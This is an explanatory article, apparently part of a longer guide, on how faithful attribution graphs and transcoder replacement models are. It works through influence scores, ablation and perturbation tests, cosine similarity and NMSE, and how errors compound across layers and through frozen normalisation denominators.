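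In the earlier example with features A, B and C, B receives 3 from A and 1 from elsewhere, so A's share of B's input is 0.75. C receives 2 from B and −1 from elsewhere, so B's share of C's input is 0.667. The logit receives 2 from C and 0.6 from A, so C's share is 0.769 and A's is 0.231. A's influence on the logit is therefore 0.231 directly plus 0.75 × 0.667 × 0.769 = 0.385 through B and C, or about 0.62 in total.

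We can also read this number as a probability. If we walk backwards from the logit, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share, we pass through A 62% of the time. If a graph has several output logits, Ameisen and colleagues average a node's influence over them, weighting each logit by the probability the model gives it.

The table compares influence with two simpler predictors and with what happens in the local replacement model when we remove each feature.

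| Feature | Activation | Direct edge to the logit | Influence on the logit | Fall in the logit on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0.51 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0.77 | 2 |

The direct edge captures none of B's effect because B acts only through C. Influence does include B's effect, but it is highest for C, even though removing A has the largest effect. This error occurs because C also receives −1 from elsewhere, and a third of the influence that would otherwise pass back to B and A is assigned to that input. Yet removing either A or B turns C off completely. Influence is also a unitless share, so it could not have predicted a fall of 2.6.

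### Two tests by ablation

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence on a sample of 20 prompts. In one test they ablated every feature in turn, using constrained patching over various ranges of layers, and measured how much the model's output changed. Their measure was the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible next tokens:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

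The divergence between two output distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 65% and 35%. An ablation that lowers the first to 50% produces a divergence from the original of about 0.05, and one that raises it to 80% produces about 0.06. The measure therefore doesn't show whether a feature supported the answer or opposed it.

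Influence predicted the divergence best, followed by the weight of the direct edge to the output and then activation. The direct edge leaves out every multi-step path, so influence's advantage over it is evidence that the graph's indirect paths carry information about the underlying model.

The correlations in this test are between logarithms, so they measure how closely the relationship between influence and effect follows a power law. If the effect grew as the square of influence, the correlation would still be perfect. Correlating logarithms therefore suits KL divergence, which grows roughly as the square of the change in the logits when that change is small. But a high correlation isn't enough to convert an influence of 0.1 into an expected change in the output.

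In their other test, Ameisen and colleagues looked at pairs of features. They ablated each source feature, recorded the activation of the target features downstream of it, and divided each change by the target's original activation. The size of this relative change had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the source's influence on the target, averaged over the 20 prompts. Spearman correlation measures how well the ranking of pairs by influence agrees with their ranking by effect, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

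The agreement could have been much worse if, for example, features that were inactive on the original prompt had switched on and compensated for the removed one. In scatter plots for three of the prompts, few pairs combined a large influence with no effect or a small influence with a large effect. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that influence is a fairly good proxy for effects in the underlying model.

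### Size, sign and cancelling paths

A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the influences and effects, so it ignores how large the effects are. If a feature has influences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three others, the correlation is 1 whether removing it changes their activations by 90%, 50% and 10% or by 3%, 2% and 1%. The correlation of 0.72 also isn't especially close to 1. Its square is about 0.52, so the ranking by influence accounts for about half of the variation in the ranking by effect.

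Discarding the signs of the edges can also make influence misleading when positive and negative inputs partly cancel. Suppose a feature receives 10 from one source and −6 from another, giving it an activation of 4. The sources have influences of 0.625 and 0.375. Removing the first turns the feature off, a change of 100%. Removing the second raises the activation to 10, a change of 150%. The second source has less influence but a larger effect. Its influence is 6 divided by the total absolute input, 16, whereas the change from removing it is 6 divided by the original activation, 4.

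Paths of opposite sign can also cancel. Suppose feature S is the only input to features P and Q. P adds 3 to a logit and Q subtracts 3, while an unrelated feature R adds 4. The absolute values of these inputs to the logit total 10, so S has an influence of 0.6 (0.3 through each of P and Q), compared with 0.4 for R. But removing S turns off both P and Q and leaves the logit unchanged, while removing R lowers it by 4.

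If we keep the signs, the path through P contributes 3 and the path through Q contributes −3, so we correctly predict that removing S has no effect. Ignoring the signs can mislead us about what an ablation will do, but it makes sense when pruning, because S caused two features that each moved the logit by 3, and a graph without S would leave both unexplained.

Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. In this example, the variant gives R an influence of 0.57 and S 0.43, which is the right order, but it gives Q no influence, even though removing Q alone would raise the logit by 3. How to find the suppressive edges that mattered to a behaviour remains an open question, according to a joint report on attribution graphs by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

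We don't know how often paths cancel. Complete cancellation between features would produce pairs with a large influence and no effect, and the three published scatter plots contain few of these. Partial cancellation would be harder to see, because it would only move a pair somewhat lower in the ranking.

### The distance between features

In the pairwise test, Ameisen and colleagues changed what each feature wrote in its own layer and the next two, a range they call arbitrary. If the source is in layer 5, the experiment fixes the MLP outputs of layers 5, 6 and 7. A target in layer 7 can then receive only the source's direct effect, because the MLP in layer 6 can't respond. The graph and the experiment are almost certain to agree on this effect. But the influence score for the pair also includes paths through features in layer 6, which the experiment blocks.

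A target in layer 12 can receive indirect effects because layers 8 to 11 can change in response. But the source is a cross-layer feature, and the experiment leaves out any change in what it writes directly to those four layers. Influence includes those contributions. The measured effect therefore differs from influence in different ways for close and distant pairs.

Neighbouring pairs, where agreement is easiest, may account for much of the 0.72 correlation, but we can't tell how much from an average over all pairs. The interesting claims in a graph are often about long chains, such as the one from Dallas through Texas to Austin. A separate correlation for each distance would be more useful for predicting effects at the far end of such a chain.

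### Results from an image generator

Several groups have rebuilt the method on open language models, including GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used replacement score to compare transcoder designs on GPT-2 and Llama. That score is calculated from influence, so it can't test whether influence predicts the effect of removing a feature.

*DifFRACT* comes closer to repeating the pairwise test, though on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. This network processes image patches and prompt words in two streams, which exchange information through attention. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They ablated each one at a single position in the original network and measured the change in the preactivations of the other 29.

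| Stream of the target feature | Graphs | Mean Spearman | Range of Spearman | Mean Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35–0.90 | 0.77 |
| Text | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32–0.73 | 0.74 |

The image result is close to the 0.72 reported by Ameisen and colleagues, and the test was harder in one respect. *DifFRACT* uses per-layer transcoders, so each ablation changed one MLP output and the rest of the network ran as usual. The measured effects therefore include knock-on effects through MLPs and changes in attention, which the graphs omit. However, the 86 graphs come from the paper's own case studies. Influence also runs only forward, so at most 435 of the 870 ordered pairs in each graph could have any influence.

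The graphs for some targets ranked the effects nearly correctly, while for others the ranking was only loosely related to the measured effects. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the values themselves lie to a straight line, is higher than the Spearman correlation in both streams because a few strong pairs dominate it. Pairs with similar influence, at low and middle levels, could differ in their actual effects by a factor of ten or more. A reader can therefore have some confidence that the strongest connections in such a graph are among the strongest in the network, but much less confidence in the order of the rest.

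High influence also doesn't indicate what a feature contributes. In Birardi and Paulo's swaps to Austin, the most influential features rarely produced the new answer, although they had between 1.09 and 2.93 times as much total influence per swap as the labelled features. Producing a new answer is a different task from predicting the effect of an ablation, but the result shows that influence alone isn't enough to choose features for a particular change.

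### Estimates from gradients

Attribution patching, an older shortcut, estimates the effect of an intervention from a gradient in the underlying model. Suppose we want to change an activation from $a$ to $a'$ and measure the change in some output $L$, such as a logit. The estimate is

$$\Delta L \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Ablation sets $a' = 0$. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every feature, whereas measuring the effects directly takes one forward pass per feature. The estimate is signed and in the same units as the output, so opposing paths cancel as they should. Edges in an attribution graph are also gradients multiplied by activations, but those gradients are computed with the model's nonlinear parts frozen. Attribution patching can use the ordinary gradient, which passes through those parts too.

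A gradient describes only small changes around the original prompt, so in the example of A, B and C it makes the same error as summing the paths and predicts a fall of 3.6 instead of 2.6.

Integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging the gradient over the whole change. As A falls from 2 to 2/3, the gradient is 1.8, and from 2/3 to 0 it is only 0.3. The average is 1.3, which predicts the correct fall of 2.6. This takes more computation because researchers must evaluate the gradient at many points. The prediction is exact only if A alone varies and nothing jumps. Integrated gradients often scales many inputs together, in which case it divides their joint effect among them. And if a JumpReLU feature jumps to zero at its threshold, the gradients on either side don't include the drop.

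*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) builds an attribution graph on this principle to study how a model detects a concept that researchers have injected into its activations. The paper integrates the effects from zero injection up to full strength. Because each source or target node needs an extra pass, it computes edges only among the most important nodes.

How well gradients predict interventions depends on which effects a study includes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tested graphs of conversations with Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Each graph used features from autoencoders trained on activity averaged over a whole conversation turn, features for single tokens, or both. For each of the 40 strongest edges in a graph, the researchers added a unit vector in the source feature's direction throughout its turn and measured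 the change in the target's preactivation.

Across 36,000 such interventions, the sign of the edge matched the sign of the effect nearly 100% of the time, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. The sign of an edge therefore seems to predict the direction of the effect reliably, at least for the strongest edges. Edge weights correlated less with the size of the effects as conversations grew from two turns to six, which the paper attributes to higher-order effects that a gradient omits. Part of the mismatch in size may come from the test itself. The edge weights depend on how active the source feature is and average over the length of its turn, but the intervention adds the same vector at every token, so the weights and effects would not be proportional even in a perfectly linear model. Adding a small vector is also an easier test of a gradient than removing a feature.

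Including weak effects lowers the agreement, as it did in the image generator. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the effects of ablating tokens in Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. In ten randomly chosen examples, the correlation was lower when the researchers included every token. They suspect that most tokens have such low scores that noise largely determines their order. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) changed each input of a transformer by one standard deviation. Gradients correlated strongly with the effects, and more strongly on linear data than on nonlinear data, as we would expect from a linear estimate.

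### Removing one feature or several

The type of ablation also affects how accurate a prediction appears. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2025 method that estimates the effects of autoencoder features with linearised interventions and keeps the largest. The resulting graph is then tested by mean ablation, which sets features to their average values instead of zero. Miller and colleagues, cited by Ameisen and colleagues, warn that faithfulness scores can change greatly with seemingly minor details of the ablation, so a correlation measured by setting features to zero may not hold for mean ablation.

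Even if we can accurately predict the effect of removing each feature alone, adding those effects may not predict what happens when we remove several together. In the example of A, B and C, the individual effects add up to 6.6, but removing all three lowers the logit by only 2.6 because the features lie partly on the same path. If two features back each other up, the sum is too small, because removing both has a large effect even though removing either one alone changes little.

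*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed features for particular names from GPT-2, on sentences where the model had to choose between two people. Before any removal, the correct name led by 3.71 logits on average. Removing its feature reduced the lead by 0.67, and the model was still correct on 98% of prompts with fifteen features removed at once. A feature can therefore have a specific, measurable effect without being necessary for the answer. The other features weren't necessarily backing each other up, since most of the fifteen may have been for names that weren't in the sentence.

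## How is faithfulness measured across layers, and what are the results?

Influence scores and case studies test particular features or the model's final output. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change in it and in the underlying model, then compared all the resulting changes layer by layer. These were fairly similar in the two models one layer after the intervention, but differed considerably many layers later.

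This test gets its prediction by rerunning the local replacement model, so it doesn't depend on the edges of any one graph. Any disagreement is therefore a real difference between the two models, not a side effect of summing paths past a threshold.

### Comparing the net changes

Both models run on the same prompt, with their attention patterns fixed at the recorded values. Fixing these patterns in the underlying model makes the test easier, because a real intervention could also change where the heads attend. The underlying model's MLP neurons and normalisation denominators can still change in response to the intervention.

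The researchers make a change at a single token position and let both models run forward. At each later layer $\ell$ they subtract the activations from the run without the change:

$$\Delta^{\ell} = x^{\ell}_{\text{changed}} - x^{\ell}, \qquad \hat{\Delta}^{\ell} = \hat{x}^{\ell}_{\text{changed}} - x^{\ell}$$

$\Delta^\ell$ is the net change in the underlying model, and $\hat{\Delta}^\ell$ is the net change in the local replacement model. Both use the same baseline $x^\ell$ because the two models match exactly on the original prompt.

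Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and that at some layer they were (20, 10) without the intervention. With the intervention, they are (24, 13) in the underlying model and (25, 10) in the local replacement model. The true net change is then (4, 3), and the predicted net change is (5, 0). The local replacement model's prediction is nearly right for the first number, but it predicts no change in the second.

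Without the subtraction, this failure would barely show. The vectors (24, 13) and (25, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, because most of each vector was already present before the intervention. The net changes have a cosine similarity of only 0.8.

Subtraction also removes the error terms, because the part of the MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct is the same in both runs of the local replacement model. If the intervention changes that part in the real model, the change counts as an error in the prediction.

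### Three kinds of change

Ameisen and colleagues made three kinds of change, because a model's response depends heavily on the direction in which we push it.

The researchers changed the activation of an upstream feature (one in an earlier layer), which altered the residual stream along that feature's decoder vectors. They averaged the main results over different intervention layers.

*Encoder-direction* interventions add a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream. This raises the feature's preactivation more than any other change of the same length, because a dot product is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction.

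In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is usually nearly at right angles to any given vector. With 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between them typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. So if adding an encoder vector of length 1 raises its feature's preactivation by 1, adding a random vector of the same length typically moves it up or down by about 0.03.

They consider upstream features the closest of the three to normal activity. A random direction may lie mostly in dimensions that the model hardly uses. An encoder direction is where the replacement model is most sensitive, but there is no particular reason to expect the underlying model to be equally sensitive there. An upstream feature's decoder vector was learned by the transcoder to reproduce real MLP outputs, so a change along it resembles a difference that could arise between two ordinary texts.

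The resemblance is only partial because a feature rarely changes alone in ordinary text, where a different word or topic changes many features together. The same difficulty arises in *DifFRACT* and the language-model case studies whenever they ablate or amplify a feature. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that interventions can push a network's internal representations away from those it naturally produces, and that the resulting changes in behaviour may go undetected. It questions how much we can conclude about mechanisms from patching results alone.

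Still, upstream features are the most relevant of the three for judging an attribution graph, because the graph predicts what happens when features change. Poor agreement along random directions might not matter to someone who only wants to know the effect of suppressing the Texas feature, but it could matter to someone checking whether the transcoder has learned the same function as the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues included changes outside the normal range for that reason. They call the whole test an imperfect gauge of the replacement model's quality.

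### Direction and size

They compared the net changes using cosine similarity and mean squared error. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$c = \frac{\hat{\Delta}\cdot\Delta}{\|\hat{\Delta}\|\,\|\Delta\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths, so a prediction that is ten times too large can still have a cosine similarity of 1.

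To take size into account, we can divide the squared error by the squared length of the true change, which gives the normalised mean squared error:

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

For one pair of vectors, the two measures are linked. Expanding the numerator gives

$$\|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta\|^2 = \|\hat{\Delta}\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2 - 2\,\hat{\Delta}\cdot\Delta$$

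Let $r = \|\hat{\Delta}\|/\|\Delta\|$ be the ratio of the predicted length to the true length. The dot product equals $c\,\|\hat{\Delta}\|\,\|\Delta\|$, so dividing everything by $\|\Delta\|^2$ leaves

$$\text{NMSE} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

In the two-number example, both net changes have length 5, so $r = 1$. Their cosine is (5 × 4 + 0 × 3)/25 = 0.8, so the formula gives an error of 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. Computing the error directly gives the same answer, since the prediction is off by 1 and −3, and (1 + 9)/25 = 0.4.

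| Cosine $c$ | Length ratio $r$ | NMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 |

An NMSE of 1 is the baseline we would get by always predicting that nothing changes ($r = 0$). From the formula, a prediction does better than this only if $r$ is less than $2c$. With a cosine of 0.5, a prediction of the right length is no better than predicting no change, and one three times that length has an NMSE of 7.

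Rescaling can correct errors in a prediction's length, even very large ones, but not errors in its direction. If we knew that a model's predictions were consistently too long, we could shrink them. The formula gives the lowest NMSE at $r = c$, where it equals $1 - c^2$. This minimum is 0.36 for a cosine of 0.8 and 0.75 for a cosine of 0.5.

### One layer after the change

For the 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues give a summary cosine similarity of about 0.8 and an NMSE of about 0.4 one layer after the change. According to the formula, predictions of the right length would produce these values, but so would predictions that were 40% too short, as the table shows. We can't tell from these two numbers alone which was the case.

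The more detailed results are somewhat less favourable. For the largest cross-layer transcoder (10 million features), cosine similarity in the next layer was about 0.6 to 0.8 across layers and kinds of change, so the single figure of 0.8 is at the top of the range. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees between the predicted and true changes, and 0.6 to 53 degrees. At 0.6, a prediction of the right length would have an NMSE of 0.8, only slightly better than predicting no change.

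The formula holds for each pair of vectors but not necessarily for averages over many pairs. Suppose every prediction has a cosine of 0.8, and half are the right length while the other half are three times that length. The average length ratio is 2, for which the formula gives an NMSE of 1.8, but the actual average NMSE is 2.8, the mean of 0.4 and 5.2. A few very long predictions can dominate the average NMSE without affecting the average cosine.

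Averages can also hide how the errors are distributed. If half the predictions were perfect and the other half had the right length but a cosine of 0.6, the averages would again be 0.8 and 0.4. A reader of one graph could not tell from these averages which half it belonged to.

Part of the agreement in the next layer may not come from the transcoder. When we add a vector to the residual stream of both models, it stays there, so both net changes include it. For example, if a transcoder's features never respond to anything and we add a vector of length 1, its predicted net change is that same vector. If the real MLP responds with a vector of length 0.75 at right angles to it, the true net change has length 1.25. The cosine is then 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the NMSE is 0.36, about the same as the reported averages, although the transcoder predicted none of the MLP's response.

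Whether this matters in practice depends on how strongly real MLPs respond relative to the size of the change. Researchers could find out by repeating the test with every MLP output held constant and reporting that score beside the transcoder's. They could also compare only what the MLPs add after the change, leaving out the part that both models share.

### Further downstream

Discrepancies between the predicted and actual effects compound as the effects pass through more layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that agreement in direction declined gradually, but errors in magnitude could become catastrophic. They describe the predictions as reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers after it.

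Errors of that size probably come from predictions that are too large. If the cosine is positive, a prediction smaller than the true change can't have an NMSE above 2, or above 1 if the cosine is at least 0.5, while the NMSE of a prediction that is too large has no upper limit. The researchers suspect the frozen normalisation denominators, which in the underlying model would rescale the inputs to later layers.

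If a graph's predicted direction is roughly right but the size is wrong, the graph may still correctly predict which later features rise and which fall. It would poorly predict how far they move, or how strong an intervention has to be to change the answer. As the direction also becomes less accurate, the graph will get more of the rises and falls wrong.

Distance in layers differs from distance in a graph. One edge from a cross-layer feature can run from layer 5 to layer 15, and the effect it represents may involve no other feature. In the perturbation test, a measurement at layer 15 includes both this direct effect and the responses of the layers in between. We therefore can't treat the decline over ten layers as the expected error for a single edge that spans ten layers, or convert it directly into an error for a path of ten edges.

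Ameisen and colleagues point out that the decline seems hard to reconcile with the case studies, in which interventions usually had the expected effects on features and answers. Much of this tension may arise because the layerwise test compares every dimension of the two net changes, while a case study mostly checks the direction of change in a few groups of features.

In the two-number example, the local replacement model predicted that the first number would rise by 5, and it rose by 4. A researcher interested in that number would reasonably conclude that the experiment supported the prediction. But the model predicted no change in the second number, which rose by 3. The error in a feature's predicted preactivation is the dot product of its encoder vector with $\hat{\Delta} - \Delta$. At an NMSE of 0.4, $\hat{\Delta} - \Delta$ is about 63% as long as the true change. The prediction will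 be very inaccurate for a feature whose encoder is parallel to this error vector and exact for one whose encoder is at right angles to it.

Successful case studies and poor layerwise scores can both be correct, because a graph can make good predictions for a few prominent features and still score low for the whole stream if its other predictions are poor.

### The size of the dictionary

For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with between 300,000 and 10 million features in total. Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately, and their replacement models matched the underlying model's next token more often. But these replacement models did not respond more faithfully to changes. Agreement in direction was similar across sizes, though slightly worse for the largest CLTs when the change was to an upstream feature. Larger CLTs also had clearly worse errors in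 magnitude after many layers.

The drop in cosine similarity is small and may not generalize, since it comes from one series of transcoders on one model. The lack of any improvement is harder to dismiss, because if faithfulness followed from accurate reconstruction, a dictionary with over thirty times as many features should have scored noticeably better. Researchers who want graphs that predict interventions over many layers can't assume that a larger transcoder will provide them.

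### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) differed only modestly on this test, even though the structure of PLTs is closer to that of the underlying model. Their cosine similarities were broadly similar. PLTs had a lower NMSE one layer after the intervention, but in the largest PLT replacement models the errors then grew slightly faster, so the advantage didn't last. The researchers suggest that CLTs may benefit in later layers from their connections across layers, which allow shorter paths through the replacement model.

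Someone who only wants to predict the immediate effect of a change might therefore prefer PLTs, but these results don't strongly favour either design over longer distances. The decline in faithfulness across layers is a more serious problem for both designs than the difference between them.

To compare the designs, the researchers had to control the size of the changes, because doubling the activation of a CLT feature and of a PLT feature can alter the residual stream by very different amounts. They changed features in layer 5 and scaled each change so that it altered layer 6 by a constant proportion of that layer's magnitude.

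The size of the intervention affects NMSE even though NMSE divides by the size of the true change. This is because the underlying model is nonlinear and the local replacement model is only piecewise linear, with pieces that meet at the feature thresholds. If both models were linear, doubling the intervention would double both net changes and leave NMSE unchanged.

The earlier example of $x^2$ and its tangent line at $x = 3$ shows how curvature makes the error grow with the size of the intervention. If $x$ falls from 3 to 2, the function changes by −5 and the line by −6, which gives an NMSE of 1/25, or 0.04. If $x$ falls from 3 to 0, the function changes by −9 and the line by −18, which gives an NMSE of 1, no better than predicting no change.

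Making the changes smaller doesn't always bring the error down to zero. For the transcoder in that example, whose slope was 2 instead of 6, the NMSE would stay near 0.44 however small the change. An error that remains like this suggests that the transcoder learned the wrong response even near the prompt, while an error that vanishes suggests that the local replacement model is accurate near the prompt but the intervention went too far. Measuring the NMSE for changes of several sizes would help distinguish these cases. A single NMSE is hard to interpret without the size of the change.

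The case studies use strong interventions, such as setting a feature to −5 times its original value. A layerwise score measured with small changes would be weak evidence of how faithful the graph is under interventions that large. Measuring with large changes, however, might understate faithfulness when a feature is only halved.

### Related measurements on other models

The layerwise figures were measured on the 18-layer research model and don't directly apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues used for their case studies, or to the open models for which other groups now produce graphs. No other group appears to have published the same test on another language model, but several have measured something related.

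Most of these measurements compare a replacement model with the original without intervening on either, so they don't show how the two would respond to an intervention. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) checked replacement models for language models of four sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For the smallest, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. The replacement for the 18-layer model matched only about half the time, but Ameisen and colleagues deliberately made the test difficult by keeping only tokens that the model predicted correctly with a confidence below 80%. *DifFRACT* replaces all 32 MLPs of the image generator and compares the final latents, the internal representation that a decoder turns into an image, on 512 prompts.

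*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports errors layer by layer for transcoders and for sparse replacements of the attention layers. In every layer, the average length of the error was less than 0.3 times the average length of the activations, and the replacements explained more than 60% of the variance. An error ratio of 0.3 means the error is roughly 9% of the squared length, which seems much smaller than leaving up to 40% of the variance unexplained. The measures differ partly because explained variance subtracts the average activation first, so reproducing the constant part of the activations does not improve the score. The perturbation test similarly subtracts the unperturbed run.

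*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) comes closer to measuring how errors propagate across layers. It approximates a reasoning model with sparse adapters and measures the NMSE between the approximation's hidden states and the real model's. It also tests hybrids that combine real and approximated layers. The hybrids' output was always closer to the real model's than the full approximation's was, and it got steadily closer as more real layers were used. The paper concludes that internal errors did not accumulate beyond what was visible in the final output.

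This result is more encouraging than the one for the 18-layer model, but it concerns ordinary text, on which the adapters had been trained to match the real model. One of the paper's controls also shows that a low NMSE doesn't guarantee similar output. When the researchers removed the bridging loss from the training objective, the NMSE of the hidden states stayed low, but the hybrids' output diverged substantially more. NMSE weights every direction in the stream equally, whereas later layers may be very sensitive to some directions and barely affected by others.

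*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides the nearest equivalent to a perturbation test on an open language model. It compares the Jacobian of each MLP in Gemma 3 4B with that of its transcoder, which shows how closely their responses match for very small input changes in every direction. The comparison treats each layer separately, so errors from one layer don't carry into the next.

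## Why does accuracy fall over longer causal paths?

At every layer after an intervention, the local replacement model may respond to the change differently from the underlying model, and the change it responds to may already be wrong because of errors in earlier layers. Large errors can therefore build up even if each layer is fairly accurate on its own.

Suppose that, along one direction in the residual stream, each layer of the underlying model multiplies a change by 1.2, while each layer of the replacement model multiplies it by 1.3. If the change starts at 1, then after one layer the true change is 1.2 and the predicted change is 1.3, an error of 0.1. After two layers they are 1.44 and 1.69, an error of 0.25. Of this, 0.13 is the first layer's error multiplied by 1.3. The second layer adds the other 0.12 by multiplying the true change of 1.2 by 1.3 instead of 1.2.

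### The error recursion

The same split works for whole vectors. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of one layer of the underlying model and $K$ the Jacobian of the same layer in the replacement, with attention patterns fixed in both. For a small change, $\Delta^{\ell+1} = J\Delta^{\ell}$ and $\hat{\Delta}^{\ell+1} = K\hat{\Delta}^{\ell}$. Write $\epsilon^{\ell} = \hat{\Delta}^{\ell} - \Delta^{\ell}$ for the error in the predicted change. Then

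$$\epsilon^{\ell+1} = K(\Delta^{\ell} + \epsilon^{\ell}) - J\Delta^{\ell} = K\epsilon^{\ell} + (K - J)\Delta^{\ell}$$

The first term is the old error after it passes through the replacement model. The second term is new error, which depends on how differently the two models respond to the true change.

For large changes, Jacobians are not enough, but a similar split is exact. If $F$ and $\hat{F}$ are the full layer functions of the two models, and $x$ is the stream on the original prompt, then

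$$\epsilon^{\ell+1} = \left[\hat{F}(x+\hat{\Delta}^{\ell}) - \hat{F}(x+\Delta^{\ell})\right] + \left[\hat{F}(x+\Delta^{\ell}) - F(x+\Delta^{\ell})\right]$$

How fast the error grows depends on how much each layer amplifies or shrinks earlier errors and on whether new errors point in the same direction as earlier ones. The table shows the normalised mean squared error over four layers in a simplified case. It assumes that the true change keeps a length of 1, each layer adds a new error of length 0.3, and the replacement multiplies the length of the earlier error by the same factor at every layer.

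| Layers after the change | Old error halved, new error at right angles | Old error kept, new error at right angles | Old error kept, new error in the same direction | Old error grows by 20%, new error in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.44 | 2.59 |

The predictions look equally accurate in all four cases after one layer. By the fourth layer, one case has levelled off at 0.12, and two are worse than predicting no change.

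The case that levels off is unlikely in a transformer, because the residual stream carries everything forward. If $M$ is the response of the layer's MLP and $T$ the response of its transcoder, then, leaving out attention, $J = I + M$ and $K = I + T$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The recursion becomes

$$\epsilon^{\ell+1} = \epsilon^{\ell} + T\epsilon^{\ell} + (T - M)\Delta^{\ell}$$

An old error therefore stays in the stream at full length unless the transcoder's response happens to cancel it. But the stream also carries the original change forward in both models, so part of the prediction stays correct. The identity matrix drops out of the new error, which comes only from the layer's own response. In the table, a new error of 0.3 could come from an MLP that responds to the change with a vector of length 0.5 and a transcoder whose error is 60% of that length.

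In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that $T$ and $M$ agreed mainly on neuron features, which are transcoder features whose encoder and decoder both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. The other features did not match the MLP's Jacobian. Neuron features make up over half of all feature activations from the middle of the model onwards, but almost none in the early layers. If the other features match poorly throughout the model, the transcoder's response is least reliable in the early layers, and a path that starts there passes through those layers first.

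### Frozen normalisation denominators

The local replacement model divides the residual stream by the norm recorded on the original prompt, even when an intervention changes the norm.

Suppose an intervention adds a vector $v$ that is as long as the stream vector $x$ and at right angles to it. The new stream vector is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, times as long as $x$. In the underlying model, the next layer therefore receives both $x$ and $v$ at 71% of their strength in the frozen model, which leaves the contribution of $x$ unchanged. The predicted change in the layer's input is 31% too long and has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true change.

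The effect depends strongly on the size and direction of the change. If $v$ is only a tenth as long as $x$, the denominator grows by half a percent. If $v$ points in the same direction as $x$, however, even a small change goes wrong. Doubling $x$ doubles its length, so after normalisation nothing has changed, but the frozen model predicts that the layer's input will double. For small changes in general, with $u = x/\|x\|$, the two responses are

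$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\|x\|}\left(I - uu^{\top}\right), \qquad K_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\|x\|}\,I$$

The term $uu^{\top}$ removes the part of the change that lies along $x$. Freezing the denominator leaves this term out.

Suppressing a feature usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalization in the underlying model scales up what remains. Suppose a component contributes 3 to a logit and everything else contributes 8. If removing the component reduces the norm from 5 to 4, the remaining contribution is multiplied by 1.25 and rises from 8 to 10. The logit therefore falls from 11 to 10, while a model with frozen normalization denominators predicts a fall to 8.

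*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives direct evidence that this happens in language models. It ablated attention heads and held the output of every later component fixed, except the normalisation factor. Letting that factor change recovered a significant part of the lost logit difference, because the factor was smaller after the ablation and this amplified the remaining logits.

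Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen denominators cause the large errors in magnitude. They also describe how the norm of the residual stream grows with depth. Heimersheim and Turner found that it grows exponentially in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, and the 18-layer research model behaves the same way. One conjecture is that each layer writes new information at a larger magnitude, which raises the denominator and makes information from earlier layers relatively small. The model would then have to amplify that earlier information in layer after layer to keep it legible.

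The recorded denominators already include this growth on the original prompt. But keeping them fixed causes the largest errors when the model repeatedly amplifies a change, because the denominators don't grow with the change and so can't limit it. Suppose the rest of the stream keeps a length of 1, and a change starts at the same length and at right angles to it. Each layer then adds half of the normalised change back to the stream.

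| Layers after the change | Size of change, denominators frozen | Size of change, denominators responding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 2.65 |

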